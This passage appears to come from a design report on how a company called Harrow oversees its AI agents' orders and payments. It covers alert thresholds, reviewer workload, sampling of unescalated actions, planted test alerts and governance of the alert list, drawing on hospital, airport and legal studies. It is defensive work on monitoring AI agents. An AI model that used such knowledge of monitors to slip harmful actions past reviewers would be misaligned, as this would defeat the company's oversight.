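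However, they drew the 100 from the 1,703 of 1,963 critical results that the laboratory had delivered within an hour. If none of the other 260 led to treatment, the true share for all critical results was about 79%. Harrow should include late and undelivered alerts when it calculates its own figure.

**The share acknowledged in time** is the number of alerts that somebody accepted within the time limit, divided by the number of events that should have triggered an alert. Published hospital rates are often high, partly because of which results the hospitals count. *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers 53,639 results at a Chinese hospital, where staff acknowledged 94.6% within 15 minutes and took more than an hour for only 1%. But the study included only results with a recorded acknowledgement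 time, so it left out any that nobody acknowledged. Thota and Bitla, who counted failures, found that their laboratory reported 86.8% of critical results within an hour and failed to deliver 10.7%.

*National survey on current situation of critical value reporting in 973 laboratories* (Fei, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) found that more than half of Chinese laboratories put their rate of unreported results at zero. For hospital inpatients, the most common reason for a failure was that laboratory staff had forgotten to report the result, and a laboratory can't count an omission it hasn't noticed. Even the 99.82% rate in *Critical insights* needs checking, because the laboratory had 6,152 critical results but lists only 6,130 as on time and 11 as late, leaving 11 unexplained.

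Records can also make performance look worse than it was. *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* reports that calls were logged for only 64% of critical potassium results from urgent tests, partly because staff forgot to log some of the calls they had made to clinicians. Harrow's software avoids both problems by starting a record when the trigger occurs and logging each later step automatically.

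The median target in the Chinese survey was 15 minutes. Harrow can allow 30 minutes for a changed bank account because no money moves while the alert is pending. Harrow should also calculate the rate separately for each team. At the hospital that He and colleagues studied, the emergency department was late with 9.5% of results and the respiratory ward with 0.9%.

**The share acted on in time** is the fraction of all alerts resolved before the deadline. An alert counts as resolved when the separate check passes or the owner records a good reason for doing nothing.

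**Alerts per reviewer per hour** is the number of alerts divided by the hours that reviewers are on duty. The clerk who handles possible duplicates gets 20 in an eight-hour shift, an average of 2.5 an hour. But if ten arrive between nine and ten o'clock with the overnight invoices, reviewing them takes 40 minutes of that hour. Harrow should therefore report the busiest hour as well as the average. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes limits on reviewers' workload among its controls. Harrow sets the clerk's limit at 30 alerts a day and sends any beyond that to a colleague.

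### Harms that triggered no alert

The fifth measure is the number of harmful actions that ran without an alert. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking only the items a filter selected can't give a useful bound on the number it missed, so auditors have to sample the items it left out.

A Swedish university hospital looked for harm to patients by reviewing 20 randomly chosen patient records every month for four years (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014, *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*). Nurses screened each record for up to 20 minutes, and a doctor then helped them decide whether care had harmed the patient. They found 271 harms in 960 records. Staff had reported only 17 of these (6.3%) through the hospital's voluntary system, so Harrow can't rely on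 complaints either.

Harrow's agents take about 1.3 million unescalated actions a quarter. The auditors sample each kind of action separately, because a simple random sample would be mostly harmless reading. They check 600 of the 26,000 unescalated orders and payments, 300 of the 104,000 record changes and messages, and 100 of the rest. Each check takes four minutes, so the audit takes about an hour a day.

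Suppose they find three harmful actions among the 600 orders and payments:

3 ÷ 600 × 26,000 = 130 harmful orders and payments a quarter.

With so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 27 to 380. Alerts led reviewers to stop or correct 260 actions, about two-thirds of the combined total of 390, but the share could range from 41% to 91%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) gives a similar warning to lawyers who use software to search for relevant documents. Even a sample of 2,400 gives only a rough estimate of the share of relevant documents found. That estimate may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee that the search succeeded.

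If the auditors find nothing wrong in the 300 record changes and messages, they can use the "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for drug side effects. If an event doesn't occur in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. Here that is 1%, so the quarter could still include as many as 1,040 harmful changes and messages.

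To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the auditors would need 3,000 checks with no harm found, which would take 200 hours. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that cleverer sampling can't greatly reduce this work when there are no misses to find. The number of checks needed grows with the size of the unescalated group divided by the number of misses to rule out. Harrow should therefore concentrate its checks where a miss would do the most harm. It should also fix the size of each sample in advance, so that nobody can stop as soon as the result looks good.

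### Planted alerts

Reviewers may also see a harmful action and approve it. To estimate how often this happens, Harrow plants five fake alerts a week among the real ones. Each resembles a past problem, such as a duplicate invoice with one digit changed. As in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, approving one has no real effect.

If reviewers catch 52 of the quarter's 65 planted alerts, their detection rate is 80%, with a plausible range of 69% to 88%. If they do equally well with real problems, the 260 real problems they caught were 80% of about 325. In that case, they approved the other 65 or so harmful actions, and the actual positive predictive value was 10%, not 8%. Harrow has to leave the planted alerts out of all its other measures.

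With five reviewers, each would see only 13 planted alerts a quarter. Someone who catches 10 may be just as careful as someone who catches 12, so Harrow should use the results to adjust workloads and prompts rather than to rank people.

Airports use the same method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, and many countries require it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of these images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. If the invoices Harrow plants look odd, reviewers may learn to recognise them rather than actual fraud.

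Planted alerts may also improve attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when they added trials with a known target and showed the students where it was. In another, detection didn't improve for a letter that never appeared in the added trials. Checking invoices is a very different task, but Harrow should vary the problems it plants in case reviewers start looking only for familiar ones.

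The person who plants the alerts shouldn't also tune the list. Apollo Research, a safety company, kept some of its attacks secret when it tested Anthropic's automated check, so that Anthropic couldn't adjust the check to fit them.

### Reviews and changes

| When | What Harrow reviews | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Overdue alerts and missed planted alerts | Financial controller, who owns the list |
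| Every week | Yellow alerts and the busiest hours | Team managers |
| Every quarter | All five measures for each entry, and any proposed changes | Review group: the controller, the head of security, a buyer and a payments reviewer |
| After a serious loss, or before a new model or tool goes live | The entries it affects | Controller and head of security |

In the hospital described in *Critical insights*, a group of doctors, nursing supervisors and managers reviews the list twice a year. Harrow reviews its own list every quarter because its agents change more often than blood tests do. It should define its measures the same way each time so that quarters can be compared. Wagar, Stankovic and colleagues (2007) did this, tracking 180 laboratories every quarter with a single definition of a successful report.

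Anyone may propose a new threshold. The controller may tighten a threshold for up to two weeks without the review group's approval, but only the group may loosen one or make a change permanent. Delay in correcting a threshold matters more when it is too loose, because a fraudulent payment may be impossible to recover. The two-week limit keeps temporary alerts from piling up. Neither the agents nor individual reviewers can change the list.

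The group's first revision concerns the entry for possible duplicate invoices, only 2% of which turned out to be actual duplicates. If a duplicate costs £600 on average and a review costs £2, each alert is worth an average of 2% × £600 = £12, so the entry as a whole is worthwhile despite the low rate.

But 1,040 of the 1,300 alerts came from suppliers who charge the same amount every month, such as landlords and telephone companies. Only one of these alerts caught a real duplicate, so each was worth about 58p on average. The other 260 alerts included 25 duplicates. The group therefore excludes suppliers with fixed monthly contracts. On the old data, this raises the positive predictive value to 9.6% and cuts the alerts from 20 a day to four.

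The new rule might fit the old data by chance. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* acknowledges this weakness in its own escalation rule, which was tested on the same cases used to design it. So in the next quarter, Harrow's software marks the invoices that only the old rule would have escalated, without alerting anyone. Auditors check a random 300 of the about 1,040 marked invoices and find two duplicates, both from landlords who had billed twice in the same month.

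This suggests about seven missed duplicates in the quarter, although the true number could be from two to about 25. Seven would cost £4,200, while the change saved only about £2,080 in review time. The group adds an alert for a second invoice in the same month under a fixed contract, so it doesn't need to restore the old rule. The new check would have caught both duplicates and produces about 40 alerts a quarter. The auditors then take a new sample to check the revised rule.

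### Evidence and judgement behind the design

| Design choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| One named recipient | Good evidence: a randomised trial at Meta found that code reviews finished sooner when software named one person |
| Separate check that the action happened | Good evidence: Singh and Thomas found that most late follow-up came after clinicians had opened the alert |
| Sampling unescalated actions | Strong: a mathematical proof, and the harms that Rutberg and colleagues found in patient records |
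| Evidence attached to each alert | Moderate: people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt supplied the missing facts |
| Escalation to a second person by telephone | Moderate: acknowledgement improved at a Singapore hospital, but other changes may have contributed |
| Triggers based on consequences | Limited: a simulation by Zhang and colleagues |
| Daily limit on alerts | Limited: Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but Yan found no benefit from a shorter list |
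| Planted alerts | Good for measuring attention if they are realistic; evidence that they improve it comes from laboratory tasks |
| The amounts, time limits, 30-alert limit and rules for changing the list | Judgement |

Harrow can replace some of these judgements with data fairly soon, because its log will show how long people take to answer and how many alerts each amount produces. The £10,000 limit for changed bank details will be harder to test, because even one successful fraud a year could decide whether it is too high, and Harrow may go several years without one.
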